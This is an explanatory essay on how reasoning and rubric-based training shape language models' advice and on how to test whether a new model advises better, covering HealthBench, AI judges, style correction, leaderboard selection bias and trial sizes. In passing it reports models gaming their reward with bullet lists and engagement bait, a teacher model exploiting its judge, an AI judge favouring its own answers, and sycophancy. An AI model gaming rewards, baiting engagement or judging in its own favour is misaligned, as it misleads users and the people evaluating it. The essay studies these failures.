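To measure the effect of this training, researchers need to test the same model before and after it. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, which had not yet had post-training. They trained one copy by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems, and trained others to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. Rewarding correct answers also improved most other abilities, while imitation damaged many of them.

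In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with problems from the same collection and added a second model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, which had already gone through ordinary post-training. The table gives some of their scores, in percent. CoQA tests whether a model can answer a series of questions about a passage, and IFEval tests whether it follows explicit instructions.

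| Model and training | AIME 2024 | CoQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before | 14.3 | 11.8 | 66.2 |
| Qwen, rewarded for correct answers | 33.1 | 53.6 | 59.6 |
| Qwen, imitated solutions | 63.0 | 1.6 | 22.0 |
| Gemma, before | 25.9 | 52.3 | 69.3 |
| Gemma, rewarded for correct answers | 28.4 | 78.6 | 68.1 |
| Gemma, imitated solutions | 31.4 | 1.6 | 23.9 |

Training Qwen to imitate solutions harmed its instruction following far more than rewarding it for correct answers did. The version trained by imitation also scored highest on AIME, so anyone choosing among the three versions by math score would have picked the one that was worst at following instructions.

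The effect of rewarding correct answers is less clear. Both models got much better at CoQA and slightly or somewhat worse at IFEval, but in the earlier experiment Qwen's IFEval score had risen from 69.2 to 70.0. Qwen's results also differed on HaluEval, a test of recognising invented information, where it gained 5 points in the first experiment and lost nearly 7 in the second. Neither group tested advice, and it would be unwise to predict the effect on it when the same kind of training on the same base model can move a score in either direction.

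Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer an explanation for the mixed results. They describe a model as first choosing a strategy and then carrying it out, and argue that the training mostly changes which strategies it tends to choose. They sorted Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by strategy and found that the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after mathematics training. The changes then spread to other questions, to the extent that the model treats those questions as similar to the ones it trained on.

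This mathematics can be applied to advice, though the paper doesn't do so. Suppose a model has two strategies, solving the problem at once and asking a question first, and at first uses each half the time. Suppose also that training on a mathematics problem raises the odds of solving at once from 1:1 to 9:1. If a question about a partner has an overlap of 0.5 with that problem, the odds there rise by a factor of 9^0.5, or 3, so the model solves at once 75% of the time. With no overlap, it would still do so 50% of the time.

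This could be one way a model learns to give advice too soon, as GPT-5 seems to have done, but training for helpfulness could have the same effect.

### Ordinary chat after mathematics training

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) tested small models on WildBench, where an AI judge scores replies to difficult, open-ended requests from real users on a scale from −100 to 100. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had ordinary post-training, scored 22.2. SimpleRL-Zoo, which was trained from the same base model on mathematics with checkable rewards, scored 4.9.

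The mathematics training probably made the model much better at chat, though it helped less than training on conversation did. The base model scored about −66, because a model that has only learned to predict text can hardly hold a conversation.

The result also depends on the test. OpenThinker2-7B, the strongest mathematics model of this size in the comparison, scored lower than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the chat benchmark WildBench, with 15.8. But it scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, another chat benchmark, with 47.7 against 37.1, and it was well ahead in creative writing.

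Bhaskar and colleagues then kept the reasoning but changed the reward. They trained models to think before replying to everyday requests, and had a reward model score the replies. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average score on three chat benchmarks developed like this:

- 10.1 for the original model
- 18.5 after imitating example replies
- 35.8 after training with the reward model, without thinking
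- 44.0 after training with the reward model, with thinking

Most of the gain came from rewarding good replies to everyday requests, and thinking added about 8 points. Models trained on mathematics therefore probably do worse in conversation because their training didn't reward good conversation, not because they reason. Training on an equal mixture of chat and mathematics improved both.

These scores come mostly from AI judges, backed by a smaller human evaluation, and the requests were for things like essay outlines and meal plans. During training, models sometimes raised their reward without improving their replies. Those that didn't think first did this with surface features such as bullet lists, while those that did used subtler tricks such as engagement bait (writing to keep the user talking). Engagement bait would be a worse fault than bullet lists in a model that lonely people talk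 to.

### Emotional conversation

For emotional support, most of the evidence comes from switching a model's reasoning on and off, not from comparing models before and after training. Huang and colleagues found that turning reasoning on had no clear overall effect on advice restraint. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) reports that reasoning made the open Gemma 4 models much better at working out what a user really wanted when they had a long history to draw on. But it hardly changed the more subjective scores, and it slightly lowered empathy in a smaller model.

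Understanding what someone wants is a large part of advising them, so reasoning could well improve advice even if the conversation doesn't feel warmer. A test that scores only warmth wouldn't detect that improvement.

How developers train a model seems to matter more than its size. Across 15 Qwen models, Huang and colleagues found that the quality of emotional support had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the model's generation and 0.57 with its parameter count. Each new generation brings both new data and new post-training, so we can't tell from the correlation which change helped.

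### A "growing chasm"

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. They are writing about measuring whether AI can do AI research, not about advice. Their evidence includes a first round of tests in which expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers AI agents wrote.

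Advice is open-ended too, and the way developers train models gives some reason to expect a similar gap. A program can check a million solutions overnight, while a careers adviser might grade a few dozen replies in a day. But advice can still improve while the gap widens, if performance on checkable tasks improves faster. Developers can also train models on advice without a program to check the answers, by writing down what a good reply should contain.

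### HealthBench and its points

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, grades replies in health conversations against written criteria. Arora, Wei and colleagues had 262 doctors write the criteria for 5,000 conversations, and each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. An AI judge decides which criteria a reply meets. The reply's score is the total points for those criteria divided by the most points it could earn.

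Suppose a user has a sudden, severe headache, and the rubric has these four criteria:

- tells the user to get emergency care: 10 points
- asks how quickly the headache began: 7 points
- lists other warning signs: 5 points
- suggests waiting to see whether it passes: −8 points

A reply can earn at most 22 points. One that recommends emergency care and lists warning signs earns 15, or 68%. If it also suggests waiting, its score drops to 7, or 32%. A reader might think this contradiction deserves a much lower score than that, since someone who wants to stay at home will notice the part about waiting.

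Scores have risen quickly, from 16% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 32% for GPT-4o and 60% for o3, a reasoning model from 2025. On a harder selection of the conversations, o3 scored 31.6% and GPT-5 with reasoning scored 46.2%. At least in health, models with much higher mathematics scores also gave advice closer to what doctors had asked for.

This is the best evidence against the idea that reasoning training harms advice. It is weaker evidence that advice improves when developers try to improve it, because these models differ in size, data and every stage of training, and OpenAI doesn't say how much each difference contributed. OpenAI also built both the test and the models. HealthBench scores what a model writes, not what people decide after reading it, and the Oxford trial found that people's decisions can be much worse than the model's own answers.

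### From grading to training

A developer can train a model on a rubric by using the rubric score as the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) tested this in medicine and science. For each question, a language model guided by a good reference answer wrote 7 to 20 criteria and labelled each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. An AI judge then used those criteria to grade the replies of the model being trained.

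The best model trained on written criteria scored about 30% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's overall rating. This shows that written criteria can help a judge. But HealthBench also grades replies against lists of criteria, so the model was trained for the same kind of test. The evidence that its advice improved would be stronger if doctors who had never seen a rubric preferred it.

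Training on written criteria doesn't always work better than training with a reward model. Bhaskar and colleagues report that their reward model produced considerably stronger chat results than a checklist-based approach. For emotional support, however, *Kardia-R1* (2025) reports that training on written criteria beat ordinary reward models in both automatic and human evaluations. The quality of the particular criteria or reward model probably matters more than which type a developer chooses.

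### How Reflection trained Beam on advice questions

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes in unusual detail how a company trains a large model to converse. Reflection built Beam mainly for coding, reasoning and work as an agent. It trained two "teacher" models from the same starting point, one for those skills and another for qualities such as safety, accuracy and helpfulness. Beam then learned each kind of task mostly from the teacher that was better at it.

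To make the second teacher more helpful, Reflection used a public collection of general-knowledge and advice questions. It cut each conversation to the user's first message and paired it with a fixed reply from another model. An AI judge compared the teacher's reply with the fixed one, using a rubric of nine attributes:

- safety
- correctness
- following explicit constraints
- understanding what the user is really asking for
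- covering all parts of the request
- anticipating needs without overstepping
- staying focused
- clarity
- a suitable tone, which excludes being robotic, preachy, sycophantic or condescending

The judge chose one of five levels, from strongly worse to strongly better, and the reward ranged from 0 to 1. Comparing two replies worked better than scoring one alone, because the judge's scores for single replies bunched in about a quarter of the range.

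In the first attempt, the teacher's scores on Reflection's own tests rose, then collapsed as it learned to exploit the judge, which is consistent with research on reward models. Reflection switched to stronger judges and harder fixed replies, and collected new human opinions every two weeks to check that the judge's ratings still matched people's. Human raters then preferred Beam to GLM-5.2, another open model, in 56.3% of comparisons. Reflection had predicted 56.5% from its automatic tests.

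That close match is encouraging, but it still rests on the opinions of raters who were judging replies to other people's questions. Five people rated each pair, and Reflection averaged the three ratings that agreed most. This removes careless ratings but could also remove those of a sensible minority who wanted something else from an adviser.

### Earning points by covering more

A reply can often earn rubric points just by mentioning something, as in PersonaChatBench's finance test. In the headache example, a reply that only tells the user to get emergency care scores 45%. Adding a list of warning signs raises the score to 68%, although someone about to call an ambulance has little use for the list. None of the four criteria takes off points for length.

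Rewarding a model for mentioning every plausible option could also raise its score while making it harder for people to pick the right one, which was already a problem in the Oxford trial.

Reflection's judge also preferred longer replies, so the company subtracted points in proportion to length. In its human ratings, covering the whole request had the most influence on preferences among early, weaker versions of the model. Staying focused became more important in later versions, because people want less once replies are all thorough. A rubric written for an earlier version could therefore keep rewarding additions that users no longer want.

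Another remedy is to give no partial credit. For tasks with many instructions, Reflection used about 22 criteria per task and rewarded only replies that met all of them, which worked better than averaging. A model then can't make up for a missed essential by adding extras, but the rule is very strict. A reply with an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all 22 only about 32% of the time.

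### What criteria leave out

Training on written criteria gives a model little incentive to learn a quality that the criteria don't mention. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI judge scored a small Qwen model on how well it understood the user's feelings, how warmly it wrote and whether it met the user's unspoken need. The reward combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one score is low, so the model couldn't make up for misunderstanding the user by being very warm. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have a harmonic mean of 0.54 and an ordinary average of 0.7.

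The training made the model more empathetic but didn't correct its sycophancy. That isn't surprising, because none of the three scores depended on whether the user was right.

Criteria for structure can also have drawbacks. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) reports that people gave lower ratings to models that relied on stock phrases such as "I understand how you feel", and suggests that training for structured, list-like help may make a model seem less warm. In *PEER*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn that reinforcement learning can also make a model repeat itself more.

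Cutting conversations to the first message leaves out the user's answers to follow-up questions, which are more important for advice. Suppose a user writes only that they are thinking of leaving their job. A good adviser might ask about their savings and whether they are likely to get another offer. In Reflection's setup the user never answers, so these questions can't lead to better advice, and the judge compares them with a fixed reply that may already offer a full plan.

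Reflection also had a good reason to discourage questions. After training on other tasks in which a simulated user held back information, the teacher began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The company penalized needless follow-ups and asking for clarification instead of answering, and both became less common. Most users probably welcomed this, but in the Fitbit study, a chatbot suggested more accurate diagnoses when it questioned people first. If the penalties discouraged even a few useful questions, they could remove some of that benefit. Other parts of Beam's training included longer conversations, which may have taught it when to ask questions.

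### Rewarding a model for admitting that it doesn't know

Training on checkable answers can teach a model to admit when it doesn't know, as a good adviser should. If a model gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. For factual questions, Reflection gave 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for admitting ignorance and 0 for a wrong answer. Under that scoring, guessing raises the model's expected score only when it has a better than even chance of being right.

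Before this training, the teacher gave wrong answers at a high reasoning setting to 41% of the questions it had declined at a low setting. Afterwards, the figure was 12%. The teacher made fewer confident mistakes, though it hadn't learned any new facts.

These were short questions with known answers, such as the year a photographer opened a studio. For advice about medicines, a developer might want a higher threshold for answering. If the model lost a point for each wrong answer and the other rewards stayed the same, it would need to be more than 75% sure before answering. It isn't known whether the habit carries over to questions that have no single right answer.

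### What developers say they aim for

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want their models to do more than please users. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, was updated in October 2026 and lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models should serve what people value, and a person's instructions are usually the clearest sign of that. So someone who asks for help writing a resignation letter should usually get the letter, though care might call for briefly asking whether they have another job.

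In its constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why, Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Anthropic accepts people's reliance on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection. It contrasts Claude with media designed to hold people's attention, and hopes people will return to Claude as they would to a friend who is good for them.

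These are sensible aims for an adviser, and they go further than the nine attributes in Reflection's rubric, none of which covers how the user will be doing in a year. But there is little public evidence that they have changed the advice people get. Neither company appears to have published a trial in which real people got advice from two versions of a model, one trained with these aims and one without.

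Reflection's report helps explain why a stated aim might have little effect. The company found that it could roughly predict how a behaviour would change during reinforcement learning from two things: how common it was beforehand, and how much better than other replies the ones that showed it scored. In its formula, the speed of change is proportional to

g × π × (1 − π)

where π is the share of replies that show the behaviour and g is their advantage in score. A behaviour that appears in half of replies changes about 25 times as fast as one that appears in 1%, if both have the same advantage. If g is zero, the behaviour stays about as common as it was. A related formula for the size of the reward gains, fitted to a single training run, had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

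Suppose a model brings up a user's long-term interests in 1% of its replies. If the judge can't tell that those replies are better, reinforcement learning will leave the rate near 1%, whatever principles the developer has published. The developer could first train the model on examples that bring them up more often, or tell the judge what to look for. But the judge would still have to recognise from the text alone which replies serve someone's long-term interests, and doctors and careers advisers don't always agree on that.

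## How can one test whether a new model advises better than the old one?

To compare two models fairly, researchers need to give both the same real questions, record the settings, and have people judge the conversations without knowing which model they are reading. This can show which model's advice people or specialists prefer. To learn which model helps more, researchers also have to randomly assign people to one model or the other and find out what they did afterwards. Both kinds of test need to be large. A preference of 53 to 47, about the size of GPT-4o's lead in Surge AI's test, takes roughly 2,200 decisive comparisons to detect reliably.

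### Versions, settings and length

The tester should first record the dated version of each model, its settings, any hidden instructions, and whether people will reach it through an app or an API. The model's name alone is not enough to identify what was tested. In April 2025, for example, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena that it had customised to suit human preferences. Willison (2025) quotes the site's operators, who said that Meta should have made this clearer and that they would add the public version too.

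Testing models at their default settings is the best way to learn what most users will get. Kumar and colleagues' result, for example, applies only to GPT-5 when it is set to reason hard and write tersely.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of careful preparation. The researchers had 149 American doctors compare answers from Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for doctors. They recorded the date they queried OpenEvidence because it has no version number. They showed every answer in the same format and in random order, and the statistician analysed the results without knowing which tool was which. However, they used APIs, and Wang and colleagues found that models can score differently in the chatbots people use.

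The researchers also recorded the length of each answer, which proved important. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its pairings and came last in the main analysis on all five qualities the doctors compared. Every tool won on accuracy more often than it lost when its answer was the longer of the two.

### Real questions and whole conversations

The questions should come from the people the model will serve. Feng and colleagues used 620 questions that doctors had sent to OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points on these questions, but by only 14.1 points on questions from HealthBench. A rival study, using questions from an organisation's ChatGPT account, found that general-purpose tools did better than specialised ones. That study also had only 12 graders and a different scoring method, so the difference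 in questions may not fully explain the opposite result.

When testing personal advice, the tester should keep people's questions as they wrote them, without filling in what they forgot to mention. Tidying up a question can supply facts that a good adviser would have had to ask for.

The conversations should also continue past the first reply. In *PatientAgentBench*, Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had ten models handle 1,200 requests from simulated patients, such as booking an appointment. The pass rate for judging how urgently someone needed care ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest. Models often carried out the request without asking about the symptoms behind it, which a test of medical knowledge would not reveal. But simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones in the Oxford trial, so the final comparison needs real people.

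There are two ways to compare the models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking in which users sometimes see two replies side by side during their own conversations and choose one. The ranking adjusts for length, formatting and loading time, since a long wait can put people off a model or reveal that it is reasoning. This method is efficient, but one model may have shaped the conversation that the other continues. Giving each person a single model throughout avoids this problem but requires more people.

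### Users, specialists or AI judges?

People who bring their own problems know things about their situation that nobody else does, but they may rate a reply higher because it agrees with them. Specialists are more likely to notice a dangerous omission. AI judges can read thousands of conversations overnight for very little money, so it is tempting to use them instead of both groups.

AI judges do best when the criteria are concrete. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, an AI judge sorted real exchanges about surgery between patients and an AI system into four categories, and matched the doctors' classification 93.1% of the time. The kappa was 0.85, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports a similar kappa, 0.81, between GPT-4o's and clinicians' judgments of how chatbots dealt with suicide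 risk.

AI judges agree less with experts on qualities that are less clearly defined. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which the correlation between AI judges and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Open-ended counselling was towards the bottom of the range.

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared how four AI judges and three people trained in psychiatry rated replies to 1,000 requests for mental health support. The AI judges ranked nine models much as the experts did on guidance and informativeness, with consistency scores of 0.85 to 0.95 out of 1. For safety and relevance, the scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.73. The AI judges also overrated empathy by as much as 0.82 points on a five-point scale.

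The low consistency on safety may be partly a statistical effect. The experts gave every model an average of at least 4.46 out of 5 for safety, so the judges had little difference between models to detect. But the scores of a newer and an older flagship model may be just as close. The experts also spent only 30 to 60 seconds on each reply, which may be too quick to catch a subtle danger.

UPHELD reports less favourable results for AI judges. Subasic and colleagues found that single AI judges' scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.23 to 0.40 for content and 0.15 to 0.35 for style. A learned combination of several measures reached 0.63 for content and 0.61 for style. The paper describes the improvement as about 30%, close to the average of the gains over the best single measure, which were 9% for content and 49% for style.

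That combination would be hard to use for new advice, because it includes measures of how closely a reply's wording matches a human-written answer. Its correlations also fell to between 0.04 and 0.32 on two other collections of conversations. A simpler combination had correlations of about 0.5 on all three collections.

Human disagreement explains some of the AI judges' poor results. All five of UPHELD's annotators agreed on only about a quarter of the items. On those items, an AI judge using a five-point scale matched them 63% of the time, compared with 38% on items where only three or four agreed. The doctors in Feng and colleagues' study didn't agree closely either, with kappas between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the five qualities.

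Feng and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude judge the same pairs of answers as the doctors. The AI judges generally agreed with the doctors about which tool was best, but not about the order of the rest. Their average rank correlations with the doctors were −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which favoured its own answers, 0.47 for Gemini and 0.27 for Claude. Combining the three gave −0.07. These figures somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because with only four tools, swapping one pair changes a rank correlation by 0.33, and the doctors rated Gemini and Claude almost equally on accuracy. Even so, the AI judges were least reliable when comparing similar models.

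Adding more AI judges doesn't necessarily help, because they can share the same faults. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. Requiring all four to approve a reply raised agreement with that clinician to a kappa of 0.56, but one judge alone reached 0.55. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that AI judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety.

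Ordinary readers have a similar weakness. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring accuracy separately made AI judges noticeably better, but didn't significantly help crowd workers.

So specialists should judge whether the advice is sound, and users should judge whether they can understand it and would want to use it. An AI judge can extend the specialists' work if its ratings match theirs on a sample of the same comparison and it comes from a developer whose models aren't in the test. None of these studies checked the judges' scores against what later happened to anyone.

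### Correcting for length and format

Leaderboards based on votes can adjust for style. The usual rating method gives each model a strength and predicts votes with the formula that reward models use. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, adds differences in style to the same formula:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference)))

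The method uses the votes to estimate the models' strengths and γ, the effect of style, at the same time. For length, the style difference is the difference in the two replies' token counts divided by their combined token count, then rescaled. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for much more when the replies have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. Headings, lists and bold text have their own terms.

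Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists. Between two equally strong models, the one whose reply is one unit longer on the rescaled measure should win about 56% of the time. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Tone matters too. Arena, as the site is now called, found that replies with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adjusting for tone and emojis as well as format lowered the rank of the experimental Llama 4.

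These corrections can remove too much. A reply about leaving a job may be longer because it covers health insurance, and the correction would treat part of the value of that information as style. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and suggests randomised experiments. In one such experiment, a tester could compare the models at their usual lengths to learn which is the better product, and then under the same word limit to learn which uses the space better.

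### Choosing the winner before the test

A developer who tests many versions and publishes only the best score will tend to publish a score that is too high by chance. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. They argue that a few large developers benefited from a policy that let them test versions privately and withhold the weaker scores. The researchers also entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them.

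Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test several versions. It also pointed out that the two copies' confidence intervals overlapped. Chance alone would produce a gap of at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But this also makes small differences in rank weak evidence that one model is better than another, and Arena now publishes the range of ranks that each model could plausibly hold.

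The two sides disagree most about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it and give inconsistent figures, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks as new votes arrive. Even 11 points would matter to someone comparing two similar models, because a 53 to 47 preference corresponds to only about 21 points on the usual scale.

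The solution is to choose the version first and then collect fresh judgements. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows several private versions, but marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release. Testers should also keep the test questions private. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on more data from Chatbot Arena, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena notes that an AI judge scores that benchmark, so human votes might not have shown the same gain.

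### How many comparisons?

Suppose the new model would win a share p of all decisive comparisons, meaning those in which the judge picks a winner. The number needed for an 80% chance of detecting this, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, is:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

For p = 0.53, this is (0.98 + 0.42)² / 0.0009, or about 2,200. The number grows quickly as the gap shrinks.

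| True preference | Decisive comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 190 |
| 55 to 45 | 780 |
| 53 to 47 | 2,200 |
| 51 to 49 | 19,600 |

Surge AI's test found no clear winner, but with about 773 decisive comparisons, it had only a 39% chance of detecting a true preference of 53 to 47.

Ties increase the number of conversations needed. With 9% ties, as in Surge AI's test, 2,200 decisive comparisons require about 2,400 conversations. In Feng and colleagues' study, doctors judged Gemini and Claude about equal on accuracy 45% of the time, a rate that would raise the number to nearly 4,000.

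The test needs more comparisons when raters or questions are repeated. If each rater judges ten pairs, and a rater's judgements have a correlation of 0.05 with one another, the tester must multiply the number of comparisons by 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45, which raises it from 2,200 to about 3,200 decisive comparisons. The same applies when many raters judge the same question, so 2,200 different questions give far more information than 50 questions judged 44 times each.

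The tester should also name one main measure in advance. If two models are equally good and raters score them on six unrelated items, there is a 26% chance that at least one item will show a significant difference. Scores on items such as clarity and effectiveness tend to be correlated, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Feng and colleagues chose their measure in advance but applied it to four tools and five qualities, which makes 20 tests. OpenEvidence's lead, with p-values below 0.001, remains significant after correcting for that many tests, but a result at 0.03 would not.

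The main measure in a test of advice should match the claim being tested. The overall and long-term rankings in the Reddit study gave different results, so testers should choose their main measure before they see any data.

### Does advice that seems effective work?

Researchers in health communication face a similar problem when they choose between campaign messages. They often ask people how effective a message seems, because finding out whether it changes anything takes much longer. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* combines 40 results and finds a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes, after correcting for measurement error. Perceived effectiveness therefore accounts for about 17% of the variation in attitudes.

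Even that may overstate how useful the ratings are for choosing between messages. *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) argues that a correlation across people can't show that the higher-rated message works better. Suppose three unemployed people read reply A and three others read reply B:

| | Ratings out of 7 | Hours then spent looking for work |
|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 5, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3 |
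| Reply B | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4 |

For each reply, the people who rated it higher did more job-hunting. Across all six people, the correlation between rating and hours of job-hunting is also slightly positive, at 0.13. Yet reply A has the higher average rating, 6 against 4, and led to less job-hunting, 2 hours against 3.

People's intentions are probably a better guide than their ratings. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results within 317 studies and found that messages' relative effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour were very similar. A tester could learn a good deal by asking people before and after a conversation what they plan to do. But campaign designers already know what they want people to do, such as stop smoking. An adviser also has to recommend the right thing, and a persuasive model could convince people to make a bad decision.

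### Adding decisions and outcomes

A trial that measures outcomes should recruit people who have a real decision to make and randomly assign them to the old model, the new model or their usual sources of help. Including the third group shows whether either model is better than what people would have done anyway. The researchers should keep both models unchanged until the last conversation ends, which may mean using an API.

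Before the conversation and again afterwards, each person writes down what they plan to do. Some weeks later, or months for a career decision, the researchers ask what they did and, where possible, collect evidence such as a booked appointment or a submitted application. Asking only whether they followed the advice isn't enough, since most of the hobby group in Luettgau and colleagues' trial said they had. Specialists who don't know which group a person was in can then grade the decision on the facts available at the time, which reduces the influence of luck.

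The analysis should include everyone in each group, even those who ignored the advice, because a model whose advice nobody follows hasn't helped.

In the Oxford trial, participants chose the right action about 43% of the time. A new trial would need about 1,560 people in each group, each making one decision, to detect an increase to 48% with 80% power. Detecting an improvement in well-being of a tenth of a standard deviation would take about the same number per group, or roughly 4,700 people across three groups.

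The table gives rough costs for detecting a 53 to 47 preference, or an effect of the size just described on decisions or well-being. These costs don't include the allowance for repeated raters and questions.

| Step | Rough cost | What a clear win would show |
|---|---|---|
| Record versions, settings and lengths | A few hours | Nothing alone, but it identifies the systems compared |
| Collect real questions | Consent and removal of personal details | That later results apply to these users |
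| AI judge | Little computing, plus a human-judged sample | The replies meet the stated criteria better |
| Ratings by strangers | $3,300 at the Reddit study's rate of pay | Readers prefer the advice |
| Users' own conversations | 2,100 hours at Surge AI's pace | Users prefer the model |
| Specialists | 510 doctors and 140 hours of judging | The advice is better by professional standards |
| Trial with imagined cases | 1,560 people per group | People make better decisions in those cases |
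| Trial with follow-up | 1,570 people per group, for weeks or months | People do better on the outcome measured |

Specialists are hard to recruit. OpenEvidence, which ran the survey for Feng and colleagues, emailed 12,000 doctors, and 149 completed the survey. At that rate, getting 510 doctors to complete it would take about 41,000 emails.

A developer could reasonably run the cheap steps first and stop if specialists find the new model's advice unsafe. Equal ratings for the two models are a poor reason to stop, because two replies that people like equally can still lead them to different decisions.
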